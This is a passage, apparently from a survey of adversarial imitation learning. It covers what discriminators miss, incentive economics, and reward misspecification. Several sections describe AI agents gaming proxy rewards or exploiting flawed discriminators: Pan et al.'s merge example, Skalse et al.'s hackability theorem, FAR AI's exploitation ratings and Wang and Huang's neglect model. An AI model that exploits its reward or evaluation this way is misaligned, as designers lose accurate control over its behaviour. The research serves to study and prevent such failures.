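The optimal expert goes right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Both pass through the middle cell equally often, so a learner that matches the expert's visits to that cell may learn either policy. The table gives the totals at a discount of 0.9 for these two policies and for a mediocre expert who alternates between cells 3 and 4.

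| Policy | Final cells | Visits to middle (discounted) | True total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 6.2 |
| Its mirror image | 1 and 2 | 0.54 | −6.2 |
| Mediocre expert | 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.1 |
| Its mirror image | 2 and 3 | 4.65 | −2.1 |

By symmetry, the optimal expert's mirror image is the worst policy. If the learner considers only deterministic policies, it is also the only other policy that matches the expert. Imitating the mediocre expert is safer because the learner then does no worse than −2.1.

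The teaching risk here is 1, because the one visible cell has no effect on the true reward. With the reward weights scaled to length 1, the reward gap between the optimal expert and its mirror image is 7.8. This is close to the upper limit of 8.3, which is the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between their feature totals. The example is contrived, since few designers would choose a feature with no effect on the reward as the only one a learner can see.

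### From averages to discriminators

Haug and colleagues study learners that match feature totals. Their paper doesn't cover discriminators, which compare whole distributions. If waiters always walk at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still half the time and runs at 2 metres per second the other half matches their average speed, but a discriminator that receives speed as an input would reject it.

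A perfect match of distributions implies a perfect match of totals, so Theorem 1 also applies to an ideal discriminator, with ε = 0. The bound is looser for an ideal discriminator because matching distributions rules out more policies. For example, if spilling depends on how much the robot's speed varies, matching the distribution of speeds will limit spilling where matching the average speed would not.

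This extra power does not help in the corridor, because the visible feature has only two values and its average therefore determines its distribution. Even a discriminator that received the entire history of middle-cell readings would fail, because the mirror policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities. The failure also doesn't depend on the reward being linear. φ(s) can have a separate entry for every state, as it does in the corridor, and any reward that depends only on the state is then a weighted sum of those entries.

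### When unseen behaviour follows from seen behaviour

The hidden mismatch in the KL identity is zero if u, given z, has the same distribution for the agent as for the expert. This is the exact condition for complete coupling. Researchers have studied it most closely for actions, which recordings of people usually don't include.

Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, argue that hiding the actions from the discriminator may do little harm. If a body has a motor for every joint and its environment is deterministic, two successive states determine the action between them, so a discriminator that receives both states already has that information. They add that even when these conditions fail, the constraints of body and environment allow reasonable guesses about the action. On their simulated walker, showing the discriminator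 the actions brought no benefit.

In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) derive the exact gap between matching state transitions alone and matching the actions as well. The gap is the hidden term in the KL identity, with successive states as z and the action as u. It compares the actions the agent and the expert use for the same transition. It is zero if only one action can produce each transition, but it can be positive for a robot hand with redundant joints, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. Yang and colleagues expected the gap to matter in most real tasks.

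Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from the standard equation of motion for a robot:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) = τ.

Here q is the robot's joint positions, with dots for velocity and acceleration, and τ is the motor torques. The three terms on the left cover inertia, forces that depend on velocity, and gravity. Two successive states give the positions, velocities and accelerations, so only one set of torques fits. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage of hiding actions approaches zero in deterministic robot environments, and that it stays small when the randomness is bounded. They consider most real robots to be of this kind.

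Much of the disagreement is about which machines fit the equation. The equation has one torque for each coordinate, so it doesn't fit a hand that has more ways to apply force than to move. It also has no term for contact forces. A gripper holding a glass keeps the same pose whether it squeezes with 5 newtons or 50, so a discriminator that receives only poses can't detect a dangerous grip until the glass breaks.

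Both proofs also assume that the discriminator receives the whole state and that the agent and expert have the same dynamics. The restaurant robot meets neither assumption. Its discriminator receives data on the gait but not on the arm, and two frames of a walking leg don't determine the torque in an elbow. The robot's body also differs from a waiter's, so the coupling between a waiter's stride and a steady tray may not carry over.

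### Discriminators of limited capacity

A real discriminator is a finite network, so it can miss differences even in the data it receives. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove a precise version of this for the image-generating networks that inspired GAIL, in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*.

Consider all discriminators of a given design with p adjustable parameters. Draw m random samples from a distribution, and build a second distribution that only ever repeats those m samples, each with equal probability. Suppose

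m ≥ c × p × Δ² × log(LKp/ε) / ε².

Then, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p), the best of these discriminators scores at most ε more on the training objective than one that outputs 0.5 for every input. In the formula, c is a universal constant and Δ bounds the size of the objective's terms. L limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters, and K limits how fast the objective changes with that output.

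A generator that only repeats roughly p/ε² examples can therefore pass for one with unlimited variety. Training the discriminator on more samples doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

This result is less of a concern for a robot's gait than for data such as images. With 10,000 parameters and an ε of 0.1, the list has on the order of a million entries, ignoring the constant and the logarithm, and that is plenty of variety for a gait. In data such as images, the number of distinct kinds can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The result also shows only that a repetitive distribution *can* pass, not that training will find one.

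A much more powerful discriminator has the opposite problem. It can memorise its training samples and so tell apart two sets drawn from the same distribution. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, propose avoiding both problems by designing the discriminator for a particular family of generators. A single-layer network is enough for Gaussian distributions, and a special discriminator with one more layer than the generator is enough for certain invertible networks. In these cases a small measured distance implies that the generator hasn't lost much of the variety in the data. Bai and colleagues conjecture that real generators lack variety because training stops short of the optimum rather than because discriminators are inherently too weak. Their constructions don't transfer directly to imitation, where the agent's behaviour depends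 on the physics of its body as well as on the policy network.

For imitation itself, Xu and colleagues begin with an extreme case. If every available discriminator outputs a constant, the measured distance between agent and expert is always zero, however badly the agent does. Their Theorem 2 then gives a condition that prevents this. If the true reward r is a weighted sum of available discriminators, plus a constant, then with high probability

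lost reward ≤ ‖r‖/(1 − γ) × (policy error + estimation error + optimisation error).

The factor ‖r‖ is the smallest total weight needed for the sum. The three errors come from the limits of the policy network, the finite number of recordings and imperfect training. A smaller set of discriminators reduces the estimation error but tends to increase ‖r‖. This trade-off is consistent with a test on simulated walking robots, in which a moderate gradient penalty worked better than no penalty or a strong one.

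The same condition covers missing inputs. Any weighted sum of functions of the gait is itself a function of the gait, so a true reward that includes spilling isn't such a sum, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a set of discriminators can tell any two distributions apart if its weighted sums can approximate every bounded continuous function. A larger network may find a subtle limp that a small one misses. But these are all functions of the inputs, so no network can detect spilled wine if its inputs describe only the gait.

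### When the policy receives less than the expert

The discriminator and the policy can have different inputs, and information missing from the policy's inputs causes a different failure. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a car that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human drivers used.

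In the numerical version, every variable is 0 or 1. The visible traffic Z and the tail light L are independent, and each value is equally likely. The right action is 1 if Z and L agree and 0 if they don't, and the expert always takes it. The expert's actions look random to anyone who knows only Z, so a policy that copies them chooses at random and is right half the time. No other policy that receives only Z does better.

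Now add a discriminator that always receives Z and the action, and vary who receives the tail light.

| Policy receives L | Discriminator receives L | Result of the closest possible match |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right every time |
| Yes | No | Anything from always right to always wrong |
| No | Yes | Right half the time, and the discriminator detects the difference |
| No | No | Right half the time, and D is 0.5 everywhere |

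If the policy receives the light but the discriminator doesn't, a driver who always does the opposite of the right thing gets the same score as the expert, because both choose 0 and 1 equally often for each Z. Adding the light to the discriminator's inputs solves this. If the policy doesn't receive the light either, adding it to the discriminator's inputs makes the problem detectable, but the policy still lacks the information to correct it.

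Zhang and colleagues also give a test for whether imitation can work when the policy lacks some of the expert's information. The test uses a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. After deleting the arrows that leave the action, one looks for a set of variables, all available to the policy, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the true reward. If such a set exists, a policy that chooses each action as often as the expert does, given those variables, reproduces the expert's reward. If none exists, no policy derived from the recordings is guaranteed to reproduce that reward in every world that fits the diagram.

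On the highway, one path runs from the action back to the tail light and then to the reward. Only the light could block this path, and the policy doesn't receive the light, so imitation fails the test. If the light influenced drivers but didn't affect the reward, the path would disappear and copying from Z would be enough. Even when imitation fails the test, the particular probabilities in the recordings sometimes make it possible. The test also covers only a single decision, whereas a real driver might, a moment later, notice the front car slowing.

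Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, study imitation over many steps. They define the *imitation gap* as the difference between the expert's policy and the policy a student learns by copying the expert with less information. The student learns an average of the expert's actions over all the states it can't tell apart.

In their lighthouse example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end, but the agent sees only the nearest cells. Until an end comes into view, the expert's advice is "left" in half of the training cases and "right" in the other half, so the agent learns to wander at random. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see one cell ahead. The expert needs 10 steps, an agent that picks a side and turns back if it is wrong needs 19 on average, and the wandering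 imitator needs 91 on average.

The averaging result describes direct copying and applies only partly to discriminator rewards. The expert never steps back towards the middle, so a discriminator that receives positions and actions would penalise wandering. But it would also penalise turning round at the wrong end, which an agent without the expert's knowledge has to do half the time.

Another example from Weihs and colleagues applies to discriminators more directly. An agent faces four doors. One is worth 1 but needs a long code that the agent could learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 and two are worth −2, and their order changes every time. Only the expert knows the order, and it always opens the door worth 2. In the data of a discriminator that receives only the choice of door, the expert uses these three doors equally often. An agent that picks among them at random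 therefore gets a D of 0.5, but its average reward is −0.67. The door with the code would give it 1, but the expert never opens that door, so D there is 0.

The restaurant robot could have the same problem. Waiters feel the tray shift and correct it. Suppose the robot's policy gets no reading from the tray. Adding a camera's view of the glasses to the discriminator's inputs will lower the reward for spilling, but the robot can respond only by walking more cautiously all the time. To correct the tray as waiters do, its policy needs input from a tray sensor.

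## Theory: when rewarding one thing reduces another

An agent can match the expert on every input the discriminator receives and still behave differently in other ways. That result doesn't predict whether the unmeasured behaviour will get worse, stay the same or improve. Economists have studied a similar problem with employees whose pay depends on only part of their work. Their models predict whether the rest of the work will get worse or improve, depending mainly on whether effort on one part of the job makes the other part harder or easier.

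### Pay for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer, the *principal*, who hires a worker, the *agent*, to do several tasks. The employer can't observe the effort put into each task and can pay only for measured results. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) gives a compact version in which the worker chooses efforts to maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort. If doubling every effort quadruples the total cost, the best contract pays half of what each task is worth to the employer, however much the tasks interfere with each other. But Zuo assumes that every task has an unbiased measurement, and the interference matters a great deal when one task has none.

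Two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers that cost, as Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, summarise the idea. For a worked example, let a be the effort on a measured task and b the effort on an unmeasured one. The agent chooses both, with neither below zero, to maximise

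w·a + v·b − (a² + b²)/2 − k·a·b.

The reward is w for each unit of a. Nothing measures b, so v stands for any other motivation for it, such as a waiter's pride in his work. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more burdensome than the last. The number k describes how the tasks interact, with a positive k making them substitutes and a negative k making them complements.

Setting the slope with respect to b to zero gives b = v − k·a, so each extra unit of a removes k units of b. Doing the same for a and solving the two equations together gives

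a = (w − kv)/(1 − k²) and b = (v − kw)/(1 − k²),

provided that neither comes out negative and k lies between −1 and 1. The table shows the results for v = 1.

| Reward w | k = 0.5 (substitutes) | k = 0 (independent) | k = −0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0.67, b = 1.33 |
| 1 | a = 0.67, b = 0.67 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 2, b = 2 |
| 2 | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 3.33, b = 2.67 |

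The first column shows displacement, as with the rigid-wristed waiter robot. The same reward doesn't affect b when the tasks are independent, and it improves b when they are complements. So we can't predict that b will fall just because it is unmeasured.

The value of v matters as much as k. When v = 0 and the tasks are independent, b is zero at every level of reward for a, including none. The agent neglects b because it has no incentive to do it, so weakening the reward for a would not increase b.

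A fall in b is a net loss to the designer only if b is valuable enough relative to a. With k = 0.5, each unit of a removes half a unit of b, so the break-even point is where a unit of b is worth twice as much as a unit of a. If the designer values a unit of a at 1 and a unit of b at 3, raising w from 0 to 2 lowers the total value from 3 to 2. If the designer values both at 1, the total rises from 1 to 2 even though b disappears.

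Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best pay rate makes the same comparison. When one task can't be measured at all, the formula takes the value of the measured task and subtracts the value of the other work it displaces. If the result is negative, the employer should not pay for the measured task.

### Baker's measure of distortion

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, examines how well a performance measure matches the employer's objective by comparing how each action affects the two. Even a very precise measure can reward the wrong actions.

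Baker's later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), expresses this as the angle between two vectors. The first lists how much one unit of each kind of effort adds to the true objective, and the second lists how much it adds to the measure. The cosine of the angle is 1 if the measure rewards every kind of effort in the right proportion, and 0 if rewarding the measure gives no useful guidance.

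The restaurant owner in the previous section gave walking a weight of 0.8 and keeping glasses upright a weight of 0.6. If the reward measures only walking, the cosine is 0.8. With separate quadratic costs for the two efforts and no concern about risk, the best such reward achieves 0.8², or 64%, of the net value that a complete reward would. (The sine of the same angle, 0.6, is the teaching risk.)

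In this simple version, the angle doesn't depend on k, so it is the same for the rigid and the flexible wrist, although the rigid wrist makes the tasks substitutes. Baker's measure therefore describes how far a reward's priorities differ from the designer's. To predict whether b will fall, a designer also needs to know how the tasks interact.

### Contracts and demonstrations

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this economics to AI. Contracts between people are routinely incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting costs money, and a court can't verify everything that matters. The paper argues that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons, and concludes that designers should plan for a gap between the reward and what people want instead of treating each gap as a mistake.

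They use Holmström and Milgrom's example of a teacher. Paying by test scores may lead the teacher to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. They apply the same reasoning to a self-driving car. Speed is easy to reward but courtesy to other drivers is hard, so a strong reward for speed may outweigh a weak and unreliable one for courtesy. A designer might do better to weaken the reward for speed, or even leave out a measure that is easy to include.

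Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law, custom, reputation and guilt supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these and will ignore the vase. In the worked example, these influences are part of v, which a person brings to the job and a robot's designer has to provide.

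Demonstrations can supply some requirements that nobody thought to write into the reward. For example, a recording of a careful worker might include a detour round a vase. If the discriminator receives the worker's position in the room, the detour can affect the reward. If it receives only joint angles relative to the body, much of that information is lost.

### Matching instead of maximising

Unlike a reward of w per unit of a, the reward from a properly working discriminator rises as the agent moves towards the expert's behaviour and falls if the agent does more than the expert.

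The worked example with k = 0.5 can be changed to reward matching an expert who has a = 0.67 and b = 0.67. A penalty for differing from the expert's a, −c(a − 0.67)²/2, replaces the reward w·a, and a larger c means a stronger reward for matching. At c = 10, the agent chooses a = 0.57 and b = 0.71. At c = 100, it chooses a = 0.66 and b = 0.67. As c grows further, a approaches 0.67 and b stays at about 0.67. Under the reward w·a, by contrast, b falls to zero once w reaches 2.

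This comparison is only an illustration and depends on several assumptions, mainly that the agent has the expert's v and k. Suppose the robot matches a = 0.67 but its rigid wrist gives it a k of 0.9. Then b is 1 − 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.4. If k is 0.5 but v is only 0.3, b falls to zero. The robot may lack the waiter's reasons for looking after the tray, and matching the waiter's stride doesn't supply them.

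The example also assumes that the discriminator measures *a* correctly and that the agent makes a single choice. A real agent maximises a sum of rewards over many steps. The three-state example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* showed that an agent can gain reward by repeating an expert-like step, so it may match the expert at each step and still maximise the number of steps.

### Is imitation less risky?

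Some researchers expect imitation to be safer than other ways of training an agent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) assesses how likely a main AI system is to exploit a "helper" system that trains or checks it. It rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, including rewards from inverse reinforcement learning. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation by behaviour cloning or supervised fine-tuning, because the main system has little incentive to exploit the helper.

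The argument for the lower rating is that imitation only pushes the agent to match the distribution of the demonstrations. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the nearest equivalent to exploiting a reward would be overfitting to them, which is relatively harmless.

Adversarial imitation combines the two categories. It aims to match the demonstrations, but it trains the agent by reinforcement learning on a learned reward, so the agent can still gain by exploiting the discriminator's errors. In the example of the waiter robot twitching beside the kitchen door, the reward no longer penalises the robot for differing from the expert and instead increases with the amount of twitching, as with w·a.

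Training the discriminator alongside the agent weakens this objection, because the discriminator learns to score each new twitch lower. The FAR AI post warns that an agent may exploit a reward model faster than a human can correct it. Co-training corrects the discriminator without a human, although the updates may still lag behind the agent. A frozen discriminator gets no such corrections, so the case for treating imitation as low-risk is much weaker there.

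Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective *consequentialist* if it evaluates only outcomes and *deontological* if it evaluates actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate human actions. They consider fixed consequentialist objectives especially dangerous for very capable agents, which can reach high-scoring outcomes by means the designer never considered.

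A frozen discriminator with AMP's inputs, which are only states, would be consequentialist under this definition. One that also receives actions would be partly deontological. But Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. They also consider a version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value, but one group's value still gives no information about another's. Imitation, by contrast, assumes that behaviour close to the expert's is probably nearly as good. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how dangerous a discriminator reward is, although the distinction between consequentialist and deontological rewards is useful when choosing the discriminator's inputs.

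### How bad can displacement get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people value, where more of each is always better. All of the attributes draw on limited resources, so lowering one frees resources for another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy reward is as high as possible.

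If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and earn more reward.

Reaching the floor isn't always disastrous. One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality gives those two 7.07 each and the other two nothing, for a total of 14.1, a loss of about 30%. The loss is limited because in this example a negative attribute also uses up resources, so pushing one below zero would leave less for revenue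 and engagement quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimising the proxy can make utility arbitrarily low. For any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. When this holds, then for any chosen level of utility, optimising the proxy is guaranteed to eventually bring utility down to that level or lower if some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value.

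A smaller example shows what the first condition excludes. Suppose the world has two attributes, x and y, that start at zero and can't add up to more than zero. The robot is rewarded only for x, so it raises x and lowers y by the same amount. If utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), each further loss of y does more harm than the last, while further gains in x soon add almost nothing. Utility starts at −2 and ends at about −20 if y can fall no lower than −3, or about −22,000 if y can fall to −10. But if utility is x + y, the gains in x fully offset the losses of y. Utility then stays at zero however far y falls, so this second case fails the condition.

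The restaurant robot can't produce unlimited losses in one evening, since it can't drop more glasses than it carries. The premise about the proxy reward matters more for imitation. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, increasing a measured attribute always increases the reward. A reward for matching the expert is highest at the expert's behaviour, so once the robot walks like a waiter, it gains nothing by diverting more resources from the tray to its walk. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a discriminator that works as intended, but it may apply to one with an error that lets the agent gain reward without limit by doing more of the same thing.

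### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let a human observe the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy reward or switch the robot off. This doesn't help in the worst case. Before the human can react, the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

The result improves if the robot doesn't waste resources. The human then chooses the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource spent. A small enough increase in the proxy must increase true utility, because the robot moves resources from where they matter less to where they matter more. The human has to choose again before the ranking changes. In the example with x and y, a gain in x soon makes y the more valuable attribute, so the reward should switch to y.

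This guarantee holds only if changes are slow relative to the human's updates, and it stops holding when the proxy can't include all of the attributes tied for most sensitive. Updating can lead to the best possible state if the robot also leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult to implement.

Updating a co-trained discriminator adds no new inputs, so it isn't equivalent to updating the proxy in this model. To add an input, someone has to notice the spilled wine, which requires a measurement that the reward lacked, and then change the feature map.

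### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that few incomplete rewards are always safe to increase. For a given environment and set of policies, it calls a pair of reward functions *hackable* if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected total of one reward while lowering that of the other, and *unhackable* if no such switch exists.

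Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently similar to it. One such set is all stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same total reward. An incomplete proxy that ranks even a few policies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable.

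A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with weights given by the reward function. If two reward functions give different relative weights, then for any policy in an open set, some small change in behaviour will increase one sum and decrease the other while keeping the policy in the set.

Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite, two rewards can be unhackable even if neither is constant and they rank the policies differently. For example, one reward might put three policies in strict order while the other treats the lower two as equal. The set of all deterministic policies is finite if there are finitely many states and actions.

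Suppose a robot chooses among three gaits each evening.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 1 | 0.2 |
| Walk like a waiter | 2 | 2 |
| Stand still on 52% of evenings and walk like a waiter on 48% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If the robot must always use the same gait, the proxy and the true value give the same ranking of gaits. If it can mix gaits, switching from the mixture to shuffling raises the proxy from 0.96 to 1 and lowers the true value from 0.96 to 0.2, so the pair is hackable.

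But the best policy under the proxy here is also the best policy under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' theorem proves that a harmful switch between policies exists somewhere in the set. It doesn't prove that training will make that switch or that full optimisation ends badly. The theorem also compares two fixed rewards, so it can apply to a frozen discriminator. A co-trained discriminator's reward changes with the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't give one fixed ranking of policies.

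### Is neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the much stronger claim that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out, regardless of the training method. In their model, adapted from Holmström and Milgrom's, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them.

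The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight. The weight is λ × (reward weight) + (1 − λ) × (true worth) for a measured dimension and (1 − λ) × (true worth) for an unmeasured one, where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real aims. Unmeasured dimensions lose weight relative to measured ones, so they get less effort than they would from an agent that fully shared the designer's aims.

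Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, quality is the square root of effort, λ is 0.5, and the measured dimension has a reward weight of 1. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. Effort is proportional to the squared weights, so the measured dimension gets 80% of the budget and the unmeasured one 20%, whereas the ideal split is 50% each. Neglect is inevitable here, but total quality is only 5% below the ideal, because the extra effort on the measured dimension makes up for most of the loss.

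Wang and Huang also propose a *distortion index*, which divides the agent's weight on a dimension by its true worth. The same example contradicts their claim that a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. If the reward weight is 0.8, the measured dimension's index is 0.9, but it gets 76% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. The agent's split depends on how the indices compare with each other, so you can't tell from one index alone whether a dimension gets too much or too little.

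The assumptions are also less general than the claim. Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny any of their axioms, but their proof also requires that each dimension's quality depend only on the effort devoted to it, so effort on one dimension can't improve another. They concede that effort on a measured dimension can benefit a related unmeasured one, which reduces under-investment. They say that under-investment persists unless the relationship is perfect, but they don't prove it.

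The assumption of a fixed budget is also doubtful for robots. A robot's leg motors don't take torque from its arm motors, and a better stride may need no more computation than a worse one. Limited network capacity or training time might act as a shared budget, but someone would have to show that it does in a given system.

Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal agent that shares all of the designer's aims. A robot that starts with random movements could improve at both walking and carrying during training and still fall short of that ideal. Under the definitions used here, this would not be neglect, because the unmeasured dimension has improved.

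A single score can control many dimensions if all of them affect it and its peak is in the right place. For example, −(a − 0.67)² − (b − 0.67)² reaches its maximum only when both a and b match the expert. Wang and Huang argue instead that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but that would make every discriminator a measure of one dimension. They report no experiments and leave tests of their predictions to future work.

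### Workers paid for quantity

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) tested the multitask model in a field experiment in Chinese factories, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. They offered workers a bonus based on the quantity they produced and also recorded quality, which didn't affect the bonus. They collected more than 2,200 observations from 126 workers.

The effect depended on how the workers were already paid. Among workers on a flat wage, the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality. Among workers already paid by the piece, it slightly increased quantity and had no detectable effect on quality.

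The model predicts the result for flat-wage workers if quantity and quality are substitutes. The result for piece-rate workers is consistent with b having already fallen as far as it could. In the worked example with k = 0.5, raising w from 2 to 3 leaves b at zero. But the example also predicts that a would rise from 2 to 3, whereas the piece-rate workers' output rose only slightly, perhaps because they were already working close to their limit.

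This is good evidence that displacement happens in real jobs and that its size depends on existing incentives. It is weaker evidence about trained policies. Factory workers get tired and have limited hours, so more effort on one thing plausibly leaves less for another. They were also paid for producing more, not for matching an expert's pace.

### Incomplete rewards in simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on proxy rewards in simulations of traffic control, COVID-19 response and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. In each, they scored the resulting behaviour with a different reward that they treated as the true one. They also varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of the policy network or the length of training.

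Across nine proxy rewards, five led to a fall in true reward as the agents became more capable. In four of these cases, the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour. (These abrupt changes led Pan and colleagues to propose an anomaly detector.)

In the clearest example, a policy controls a car that is about to join a motorway. The true reward favours short average journey times, and the proxy favours high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones stop it on the slip road because merging would slow down the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never completes its journey.

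Two of the other proxies are closer to a discriminator with missing inputs. One measured speed only near the merge, so what happened on the rest of the road didn't directly affect the reward. The other left the political cost of restrictions out of the COVID-19 reward. More capable agents did worse on the true reward in both cases. Only the merge proxy limits where behaviour is measured, and one example isn't enough to tell how often that kind of omission causes harm.

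The other four proxies were also wrong but caused no such fall. This fits the worked example, where a partial reward can leave unrewarded behaviour unchanged or even improve it. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often incomplete rewards fail in practice. The proxies also reward more or less of some quantity rather than similarity to an expert. The results are therefore evidence about maximising an incomplete reward, and apply to imitation mainly when an agent has found a way to exploit its discriminator.

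More recently, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan asked three language models, including GPT-5.4, to produce lists of academic references. The designer wanted a particular balance of topics but could specify only broader topics in the prompt. Combining lists from several copies of a model, each with a different prompt, widened the range of lists the designer could obtain. The test used prompts instead of training, so it can't show whether a stronger reward displaces anything. But it is a current example of instructions that are too coarse to specify what the designer wants, even when the model can produce the missing material.

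## Experiments that change what the discriminator sees

Several groups have trained the same agent with different discriminator inputs, usually to improve imitation rather than to study neglect. Removing an input often did no harm and sometimes helped. But most of these groups scored the agents on the task, and a good task score doesn't show that the agent still matched the expert on the withheld feature.

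### Hiding actions and joint angles

Merel and colleagues ran two of the simplest tests. In the first, they trained a simulated two-legged walker with ordinary reinforcement learning to run at 5 metres per second, and recorded 100 episodes. They then trained imitators whose discriminators received either states and actions or states alone. With tuned training settings, both kinds of imitator did well on the original running reward.

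That reward depended mostly on speed, with a small penalty for effort, so an imitator could have used rather different torques from the expert's and lost little reward. Its torques were probably close to the expert's, because the wrong ones would soon have produced the wrong positions and velocities, which the discriminator received. This looks like coupling, although nobody compared the torques.

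The second test used a simulated two-link arm that had to reach a target that moved every second. One discriminator received the joint angles, the joint velocities and the vector from hand to target, while the other received only the vector. The two imitators performed about equally well. A three-link arm also learned the task from the two-link arm's recordings when its discriminator received only the vector.

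This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the score was based on the distance between hand and target, again with a small penalty for effort. The vector determines that distance, so the test mainly checked whether the agents had matched a measured dimension. A three-link arm can hold its hand in one place with its joints in many different positions, so finding out whether the joints were coupled to the hand would have required examining the joints.

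### When more inputs make imitation worse

Giving the discriminator more information can also make an agent perform worse. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (2018) describes an example in which a simulated robot arm learned to stack one block on another from 30 human demonstrations. Its reward gave equal weight to a discriminator and to a task reward for reaching, lifting and stacking. The discriminator normally received information about the blocks, such as their positions relative to the gripper, but not the state of the arm. Agents trained this way learned to stack and scored above 400. When the discriminator also received the full state of the arm, the agents learned only to lift the block and scored between 200 and 300. Whether the discriminator received the actions made little difference.

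The paper's explanation is that the arm's state led the discriminator to focus on irrelevant aspects of the movement. A discriminator needs only one reliable difference to separate the agent from the expert, and that difference may have nothing to do with the task. If the discriminator relies on an irrelevant difference, the agent gets little guidance about stacking.

This problem is extreme when the learner can't perform the expert's actions. Suppose the expert can step diagonally and the learner can only step forwards or sideways. A discriminator that receives two successive positions can always distinguish the learner from the expert, even if the learner follows the expert's route as closely as it can. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) considers giving the discriminator one state at a time, but finds that this requires many expert observations. The paper also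 tries pairs of states that are further apart in time. Two of the learner's steps can end where one diagonal step does, so these pairs don't necessarily distinguish the learner from the expert.

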